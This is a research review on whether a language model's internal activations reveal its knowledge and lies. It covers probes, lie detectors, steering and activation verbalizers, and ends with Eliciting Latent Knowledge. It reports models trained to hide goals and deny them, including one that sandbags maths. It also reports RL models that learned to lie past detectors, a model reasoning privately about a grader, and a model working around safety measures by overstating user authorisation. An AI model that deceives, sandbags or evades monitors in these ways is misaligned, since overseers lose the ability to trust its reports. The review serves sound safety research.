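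For two of the three models, another model's activations predicted success on the full sets of factual questions about as well as the model's own. On maths questions, they worked as well for all three. Gemma's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' successes. This suggests that Gemma's activations represented the questions better in general, rather than carrying special information about Gemma itself.

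One explanation is that the models tend to fail on the same questions. Both were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. So a signal that perfectly tracked Gemma's successes would correctly predict Llama's results about 80% of the time, even if it had nothing to do with Llama.

So the researchers tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations did predict its success slightly better than another model's did. It is hard to read from one model what another has memorised about a subject. With a larger Qwen model added as a possible outside source, the advantage for the three original models was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over the layers, and 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layer. Most of these differences were statistically significant. The advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths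 of the way through the network and grew from there, which fits the stages of recall.

For maths, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage, and on a set of school-level problems other models' activations usually did better. How hard a calculation is depends mostly on the problem, which every model receives.

The test may exaggerate the advantage for facts. On questions where Gemma is right and Llama is wrong, any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed misleads a probe that uses it to predict whether Llama will. Using only such questions therefore penalises the outside probe as well as removing its usual help. The result is good evidence that each model's activations contain something specific to that model, but the benefit in ordinary use is closer to that on the full sets, where it was small or absent.

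Much of what these probes detect seems to be how familiar or difficult a question is. When the researchers reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their accuracy on factual questions. Familiarity can't explain *Inside-Out* in the same way, because its probe compares answers to a single question, so the question's difficulty is the same for each answer. Hidden knowledge also doesn't need to be unique to one model. If Llama's activations also ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", Gemma would still contain the information without using it.

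## Can a model's lies be read from its internal activity?

To test a truth probe on a statement such as "Baghdad is in China", researchers only need to look up whether the statement is true. To test a lie detector, they also need to know what the model took to be true when it answered, which they can't look up. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying. It could give the same answer if it still took the sky to be blue, if the training had changed what it takes to be true, or if it had learned the sentence as a reflex, with nothing inside the network marking it as false.

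### Finding out what the model takes to be true

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test a detector properly. Their main concern is strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A poker player's bluff is strategic in this sense, whereas an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector that works on it might not work on a model that deceives strategically.

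Role-play causes a second problem. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK counts this as a lie, though the model may just have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

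A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

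Asking more questions doesn't settle what a model believes, because a model keeping up a lie will lie in those answers too. Researchers therefore have to establish the belief in some other context and assume that it carries over. But as Cooney and colleagues note, showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method can already expose. A detector that catches all of these could still miss other lies.

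The definition of a lie used so far requires only that the model say something it knows is false, not that it intend to deceive. This makes lies easier to identify, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. They can also label lies using the chain of thought, since a model that writes "I should hide this" leaves little doubt about its intent. But if every labelled lie comes with written evidence, the test can't show whether a detector would catch a lie that the model never wrote about.

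### Four kinds of detector

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on honest and dishonest prompts. In their version, Cooney and colleagues gave the model factual statements after an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They cut the last five words of each statement and trained the probe on the last five tokens that remained. To score a new answer, they averaged the probe's output over all the answer's tokens.

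To use a follow-up probe, Cooney and colleagues ask the model whether it lied in its last message, then read its activations at the "yes" or "no". They trained the probe on conversations about which country a city is in, with prompts telling the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.

Another detector, which Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues developed in 2023, needs only the probabilities of the model's answers. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and for each one calculates

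$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A classifier then uses the 50 numbers to decide whether the earlier answer was a lie. This can work if lying changes how a model answers other questions.

The simplest method is to have another model judge the conversation. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the full text, including the chain of thought but not the system prompt, and had it rate its confidence that the model had lied on a scale from 0 to 10. They counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie.

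For the other three detectors, they chose a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests. Small errors in setting this threshold can change the results a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges each answer by its average token score. With a threshold based on these averages, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on the role-playing test, down from 96%.

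### Lies from prompts and lies from training

The UK AI Security Institute published Cooney and colleagues' comparison of the four detectors in June 2026. The researchers first tested lies that a prompt had asked for. They took trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added either one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

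Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The probe trained on honest and dishonest prompts had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on the small Qwen3-4B and 0.91 on GLM-5.1. But the judge's improvement may partly reflect which models write out their reasoning. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same capability score, yet the judge reached 0.85 on Qwen, a reasoning model, and 0.53 on Llama, a non-reasoning model.

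The harder test used model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of them and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Many were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable. Even without any such training, it said it had a hidden objective. False confessions to four hidden traits also appeared in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

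They therefore built 13 new ones from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type secretly assumes the user is a woman, another invents citations on AI safety, and a third deliberately fails maths questions asked in English. To make each one, they wrote a system prompt describing the secret behaviour, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had another model tidy them up. They then trained the Qwen model on these responses without the prompt. The resulting models mention their secret in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers. When asked about the user's gender, one reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then answers that it has no information.

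The researchers kept only lies where the chain of thought clearly showed the belief. Since the models had learned to write such reasoning, the researchers also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks. For example, when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, a model that believes the user is a woman should write "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. In 60% of these tasks with the older Qwen version and 78% with the newer one, the gender models used the gender they had learned. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

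They then asked each model about its own secret and about secrets it didn't have, such as whether it knew the user's hair colour. These are the median results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from honest and dishonest prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
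| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did much better on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This is partly because the researchers, to verify the beliefs, had kept only lies with clear evidence in the chain of thought. Those were the lies that a judge reading the chain of thought was most likely to catch.

The thresholds explain some of the other detectors' poor results. A detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of only (5% + 99%) / 2 = 52%, even if a lower threshold would separate the two groups fairly well. The first probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so its scores did partly distinguish lies from honest answers. But an auditor who doesn't know which answers are lies has no easy way to find the better threshold.

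Training isn't the only reason for the drop either. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt, the first probe and the unrelated questions were already at or near chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. Their AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.70, so some signal remained, but these two detectors evidently don't transfer well to this kind of lie. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so its lower score on the trained gender models is probably due to the training.

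Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they can be one of several tools for finding bad behaviour, for which a moderate signal is enough. The strong hope is that they can justify claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal". Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% suspicion that a model has such a goal. The model denies it, and a detector that catches 31% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers (a balanced accuracy of 0.65) doesn't flag the denial. The remaining suspicion is

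$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.69}{0.2 \times 0.69 + 0.8 \times 0.99} \approx 15\%$$

To bring it down to 5%, the detector would have to catch about 79% of lies with the same false-alarm rate. The auditor would also need to know that the detector performs this well on that model. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from the strong hope but that the weak one remains plausible. They didn't train any models to evade the detectors, and such training could make lies harder to catch.

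### Harder tests and better probes

Probes also do badly on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. But training probes on larger and more varied data has given much better results on most of the AI Security Institute's models.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) explains why part of Liars' Bench is so difficult. In one of its seven datasets, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that they know it. For Llama-3.3-70B, 78 lies and 112 honest answers consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," so a detector cannot tell them apart by the wording of the reply.

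The researchers compared the model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, always followed by the same scripted denial. The resulting direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third. However, when they set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught even half of the lies on any model. Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. In another of its datasets, the results of an automated check by Cooney and colleagues conflicted with the answer key for 34% of Llama's supposed lies.

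Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half of which contain a falsehood. In most of the conversations with a falsehood, the model contradicts a well-known fact or something stated earlier, so the researchers could label them without testing each model's beliefs. Their largest probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

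They tested the probe on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own, with the chain of thought removed. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the maths model. The median was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the follow-up probe in the earlier study. They did just as well without a probe by asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of its admitting and denying the lie, which gave a median of 0.913. They tested only lies that a judge had identified from the chain of thought, so their results have the same selection problem as the earlier study's.

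The low score on the maths model shows why the circularity matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right, because the model may not believe it has the secret goal in that context. As evidence, they report that AUROC rose to 0.93 after they added an example of the secret behaviour to the conversation. They may be right, but the earlier study counted the same denials as lies. Unless researchers agree on what the model believes, they can't tell whether the detector missed a lie or the label was wrong.

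The model they built themselves promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only to business customers, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials when the system prompt described the user as a free customer. Perhaps the model doesn't represent itself as having a hidden goal in that setting. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would probably find nothing wrong.

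### Translating activations into words

A lie detector measures only what it was built to measure. Other methods are meant to put whatever an activation vector contains into words, which could reveal a secret that nobody thought to look for.

The simplest version applies the model's own final step to a vector from an earlier layer. The Jacobian lens, which Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, use to choose where to place probes, first estimates how a change at that layer affects the last one:

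$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\bar J_\ell\,h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, and $\bar J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change there on the final layer. The result is a list of words that the model is close to saying. When two models navigated a grid, the lens identified their next move, out of four directions, with only 27% and 33% accuracy. Linear probes at the same layers reached 80% and 50% on the tokens where the lens gave direction words the most probability. So the lens helped locate the information but couldn't extract it well.

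*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives these activations in place of some of its input tokens. It learns from tasks such as predicting the neighbouring text or answering questions about the system prompt.

This training requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that by using two copies of the model. The first, $V$, turns an activation vector $h$ into a short text, and the second, $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

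$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The idea is that if $R$ can rebuild the vector from a text, the text must contain much of the vector's information. The texts preserved 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the text suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time.

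These texts also contain made-up information. The text for a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore put more trust in general themes, and in claims that recur over several tokens, than in details.

A more basic objection is that such methods may only restate the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on facts such as a country's currency. With Llama, a trained translator of activations was right 64% of the time on average, as was the same model given only the original text. With Ministral, accuracy was higher with the text (68%) than with the activations (61%). When the translating model contained facts that were missing from the model whose activations it translated, it tended to use those facts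 in its answers.

This objection is especially serious for lie detection. If a translator reports that a model "is hiding something" because the conversation sounds suspicious, it is only doing what a judge does by reading the transcript, in a more complicated way. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reading activations can beat reading the transcript only where the activations contain something that the input doesn't, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning. Oracles have recovered such secrets, but according to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers still debate how much of these methods' output goes beyond the input text. Another problem is vagueness. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were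 too vague to check.

### Internal readouts in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, explains that Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find directions with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a*, from the same notes, reports that internal signs of concealment and manipulation regularly appeared when the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them. The model also occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work without writing this down.

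Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders in Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The texts the autoencoders produced suggested that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers couldn't check this against the model's actual beliefs, but they showed that such texts were more common in test conversations than in real ones, and rarer when the tests were more realistic.

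These findings support the weak hope, since they help investigators decide where to look. They don't measure how often a model lies. A direction labelled "concealment" might be active because the model is hiding something or because it is processing the idea of hiding. In either case, the activity doesn't identify a particular statement that the model takes to be false.

Anthropic has kept such analyses in later cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Mythos 5.2, which has separate sections on honesty and on internals. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-horizon strategic deception, but did find rare cases in which the model worked around safety measures, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This is reassuring about the kinds of deception that the monitoring can detect, but the experiments with trained liars give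 little reason to assume that it can detect every kind.

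## Can internal signals be used to make a model more truthful?

A detector too weak to prove a model honest could still help improve its answers. Developers can change the activations while the model writes, show a probe's reading next to the answer, or include the reading in the training reward.

### Steering towards truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced a steering method (ITI for short) that *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) still used as a baseline three years later. It changes the outputs of selected attention heads in four steps:

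1. Run questions from TruthfulQA, the test built from popular misconceptions, through the model with true and false answers attached. Save every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head. In LLaMA-7B, many heads were no better than chance, but the best one was right 83% of the time.
3. Keep the most accurate heads and compute a difference-in-means direction for each, pointing from false answers to true ones.
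4. While the model writes, push the output of each chosen head along its direction at every new token.

If $a$ is a head's output, the push is

$$a \;\to\; a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The researchers settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15 for LLaMA-7B, so they moved each head's output by 15 standard deviations. The added vector is always the same, so steering needs almost no extra computation.

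TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true, so its main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. The LLaMA methods in this table could use only 5% of the questions as examples. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that other groups trained to follow instructions.

| Model | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
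| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the examples | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca with ITI | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

Alpaca's score doubled, which was a striking result in 2023. But steering also made some models less helpful. About 93% of Vicuna's answers were informative before steering and about 84% afterwards (the second column divided by the first). Stronger steering made LLaMA answer "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain strength the combined score fell.

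Steering raised multiple-choice scores much less, by under six points. In this version of the test, the model doesn't write anything, and the answer with the highest probability counts as its choice. Steering may therefore have changed how the models answer, for instance by making them more cautious, more than the probabilities they assign to claims. The same directions raised LLaMA's scores on three general knowledge tests by 1.5 to 4.7 points. These small gains fit the later experiments in which steering along truth directions hardly ever corrected a wrong answer.

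Later methods have mostly tried to reduce the side effects. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to choose the adjustments. Its method raised Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17% while more than 96% of the answers stayed informative. *LinEAS* (2025) reports gains of up to almost 5% and 7% on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, using 1,024 examples. With only 32 examples, a rival method made two Qwen models less accurate than without steering. All of these gains are on TruthfulQA, where a method can do well by learning to avoid famous misconceptions, so they are weak evidence of truthfulness about obscure facts.

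### A probe as the source of the confidence figure

A probe can also supply the confidence in a model's answer without changing the answer itself. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from news articles. The model ends each forecast by stating the probability that it is right. The researchers trained a probe on activations from layer 21 of 36, combined across many tokens, to predict whether the forecast would turn out to be right. They then repeated the experiment with two general-purpose GLM models.

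| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The Eternis model was overconfident mainly at the top of its range. When it stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. The probe's estimates were close to the actual hit rates throughout. They also stayed better calibrated than the model's on two sets of questions from other news sources, although the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.14 on one of them.

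For the Eternis model, the two AUROCs are nearly equal, so the probe's only advantage was that its numbers were on the right scale. A developer might get much of the same benefit by comparing the model's past stated confidence with the results and correcting it to match. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on competition maths, with a Qwen model already trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

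With the GLM models, the probe also ranked forecasts better, but some of the reasoning given to the probe already contained the answer or a probability. After the researchers removed those cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe kept a clear advantage of 0.11 in AUROC, but GLM-4.7-Flash's advantage of 0.055 was no longer statistically significant.

The probe also picked up influences that the model didn't mention. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the Eternis model's prompt, which changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it does from one attempt to the next. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 cases. The researchers call this a lie detector, but a model can leave an influence out of its reasoning without lying.

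### Flagging invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find the doubtful parts of a long answer by scoring each token as the model writes it (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*). They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because an entity has a clear beginning and end, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

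To get labels, they had models write detailed answers about subjects such as medicine, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported or not. In "born in 2002", only the last token may be wrong, so labelling every token of the phrase as false would confuse the probe. Training therefore came to focus on the highest score within each entity:

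$$\text{score of an entity} = \max_{i\,\in\,\text{entity}} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probe's probability that token $i$ belongs to an invented entity. For an invented entity, one high-scoring token is enough. For a real one, every token has to score low.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Also training small additions to the network raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, reached only 0.71. On short trivia answers the gap was smaller, and for Llama-3.1-8B the spread of the token probabilities scored higher (0.94) than the linear probe (0.92). *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small nonlinear networks detect invented entities better than linear probes do.

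These scores are still too low for many uses. At a threshold where it wrongly flags 10% of real entities, the better probe catches 72% of invented ones. In an answer with 50 real entities and 10 invented ones, it would flag about seven of the invented entities and five of the real ones. Errors in the labels also limit the results. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 81% of them but marked 16% of the unchanged entities as false.

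Obeso and colleagues also had a program stop the model and output "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider this impractical for real products.

The method isn't designed to detect false links between real entities, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, and these errors are also among the hardest for probes to separate from correct recall. But the probes do detect something fairly general, since a probe trained on one model's text usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when it scored another model's text.

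### Rewarding a model with its own probes

Instead of stopping at a doubtful claim, a system can ask the model to reconsider it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B to do this well, with probes providing the reward:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and a second estimates which of them are false.
2. In a separate conversation, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct each doubtful claim.
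3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. These scores are the reward in reinforcement learning.

The researchers had trained the probes to imitate the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Rewards from the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, while Gemini's verdicts would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of these percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. The last 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained Gemma already had about 31% fewer hallucinations. So the main benefit came from monitoring the model with probes, and training added to it.

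The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it didn't improve by saying less. But the probes caught only 56% of the false claims that remained, and the model mishandled 42% of those it had a chance to fix. Gemini also graded the final results, so any consistent mistakes it made would affect both the training and the test, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

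A model trained on a probe's score may learn to raise the score without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could then influence the score only through the text it wrote, not by changing how its own activations represent that text. They found no sign that the model learned to evade the probes, but they say this might change with more training.

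### Training against a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) directly studies this risk in a setting where lying is rewarded. Each of its 65,000 examples gives the model background facts, including an embarrassing one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The data includes a truthful and a deceptive reply to each question. A reply counts as deceptive if it contradicts the background facts, so the researchers don't have to establish what the model believes.

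They imagine two kinds of people rating the replies. Ordinary raters can't spot the lies and prefer them because they sound better. Expert raters can spot them but are expensive, so they check only the replies that a linear probe flags. A lie that escapes the probe is worth 2 points, a truthful reply 1 point and a lie that the probe catches −1. If the probe caught a random share $r$ of all lies, a lie would earn on average

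$$2(1-r) - r = 2 - 3r$$

This is less than the 1 point for the truth as soon as $r$ exceeds one third. But the outcome in training depended on much more than this average:

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of replies | 82% | 15% |

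When the detector's hit rate was below about 70% to 75%, reinforcement learning produced models that deceived in more than 85% of their replies, almost always without setting off the detector. This is probably because detectors miss some kinds of lies more often than others, so a model that tries many replies can find the kinds that earn the full 2 points. Learning from fixed pairs gives the model little chance to find them, and the share of deceptive replies under that method stayed below 25% at realistic hit rates, close to the 22% before training.

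The outcome also depended on how strongly training penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. Many of the evasive models' lies still scored higher than truthful replies, but not high enough to cross the threshold used in training. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping a separate detector out of training, so that developers can check whether the model has learned to evade the first one.

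Developers can also put a probe's score directly into the reward. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier research this taught models to evade the probe, unless the penalty for drifting from the original model or the weight on the probe's score was high enough. The paper uses the detector only when rating replies, as before, and extends the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters.

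With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of replies that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. This is encouraging, because larger models might instead have become better at exploiting the detector's weaknesses. But better detectors don't explain the whole trend, since the larger models also deceived less before reinforcement learning began. Penalising every flagged reply, without using expert raters, gave about the same result.

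The detectors worked less well on unfamiliar material. Those trained on lies from the MASK benchmark kept deception almost as low, but for Qwen models they wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful replies when set to catch 90% of lies.

An appendix to the study points to a more serious problem. The researchers had collected lies in the models' own words, mostly by instructing the models in the prompt to deceive. On this material, the detector's AUROC was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But some of the lies came without any such instruction, and the detector flagged only 9% of these for the smaller model and 2% for the larger one. When the researchers compared each of these uninstructed lies with the truthful reply to the same prompt, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72.

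A high overall score can hide this because unprompted lies were rare. They made up only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive replies, or about 4%. A detector that was perfect on the other 96% and guessed at random on these would still have an AUROC of

$$0.96 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.98$$

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't see this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and some "deceptive" replies disclosed the embarrassing fact almost as plainly as the truthful ones, so a few of the labels may be wrong. But developers most want to train away the lies that nobody asked for. If a detector misses 98% of them, ordinary raters decide how those lies are rewarded, which is the problem the detector was supposed to solve.

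### Methods that leave the network closed

Probes and steering are worth using only if they beat methods that rely on the model's text alone. The evidence is mixed. Putting examples in the prompt beat ITI on TruthfulQA. But Prasad and colleagues had Gemma propose 256 corrections for each false claim, and choosing the best one with a probe worked nearly 15 percentage points better than asking Gemma to rate them, which is another sign of hidden knowledge.

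Simple methods have worked well against lying. In November 2025, Anthropic compared a range of techniques on models that lie in different ways. The best were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples of honest behaviour, neither of which requires access to the activations.

OpenAI tried a different approach in December 2025, training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession, a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault carries no penalty. In tests of hallucination, instruction following, scheming and cheating on tasks, the confessions often disclosed problems that the answers had concealed. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

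Anthropic and OpenAI used different models and tests, so their results don't show which method is better. Rewarding confessions has the same weakness as other rewards, because someone or something has to judge whether the report is honest. A model can confess only to faults it has detected, so confessions won't reveal a popular misconception that the model treats as true.

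## How much of the difficulty comes from not understanding the network?

Calibration rewards, lie detectors and confessions all depend on someone who can tell which answers are right. If people fully understood a network, they might not need that judge, because they could read off which claims the network represents as true. But they don't know the procedure that leads from a question to a particular answer, as Keller and Eisenmann put it. How much this matters depends largely on whether anyone can check the answer another way.

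### A diamond that only looks safe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the best-known argument that much of the difficulty comes from not understanding the network. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary automated vault that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's cameras will show. A search program tries many plans and picks one whose forecast video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and under some of them a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks just as it would if the diamond were safe.

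To forecast that video, the predictor must somehow have computed that the camera will stop showing the real room. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by training an extra output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

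- The direct translator finds what the predictor has computed about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that answer.

| Case | Diamond | A person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Training: theft in plain view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
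| In use: theft behind a fake picture | Stolen | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The two reporters agree on every training example, so they have the same loss, and the data gives no reason to expect the translator rather than the simulator. Labelling errors even favour the simulator. If people mislabel one case in 100 in a predictable way, the simulator can match every label, while the translator can match only 99%. The same ambiguity affects chatbots. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* includes an imagined dialogue in which a model is asked if it is now completely honest. The model calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe and answers "Yes".

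Labelled examples of lies resolved the same kind of ambiguity in the game with allies and rivals. But in the vault, the examples that would distinguish the reporters are thefts that people can't detect, so nobody can label them.

### Trying to rule out the human simulator

Better-informed people can label more cases, but a reporter that imitates a human observer can improve along with them. Suppose a person plans the tampering and then labels the result. The camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of, and the planner uses number 9. A reporter gets the label wrong if it imitates an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, but gets every label right if it imitates one who checks all hundred. Even then, it fails when the vault's AI uses a fact about transistors that no human has discovered.

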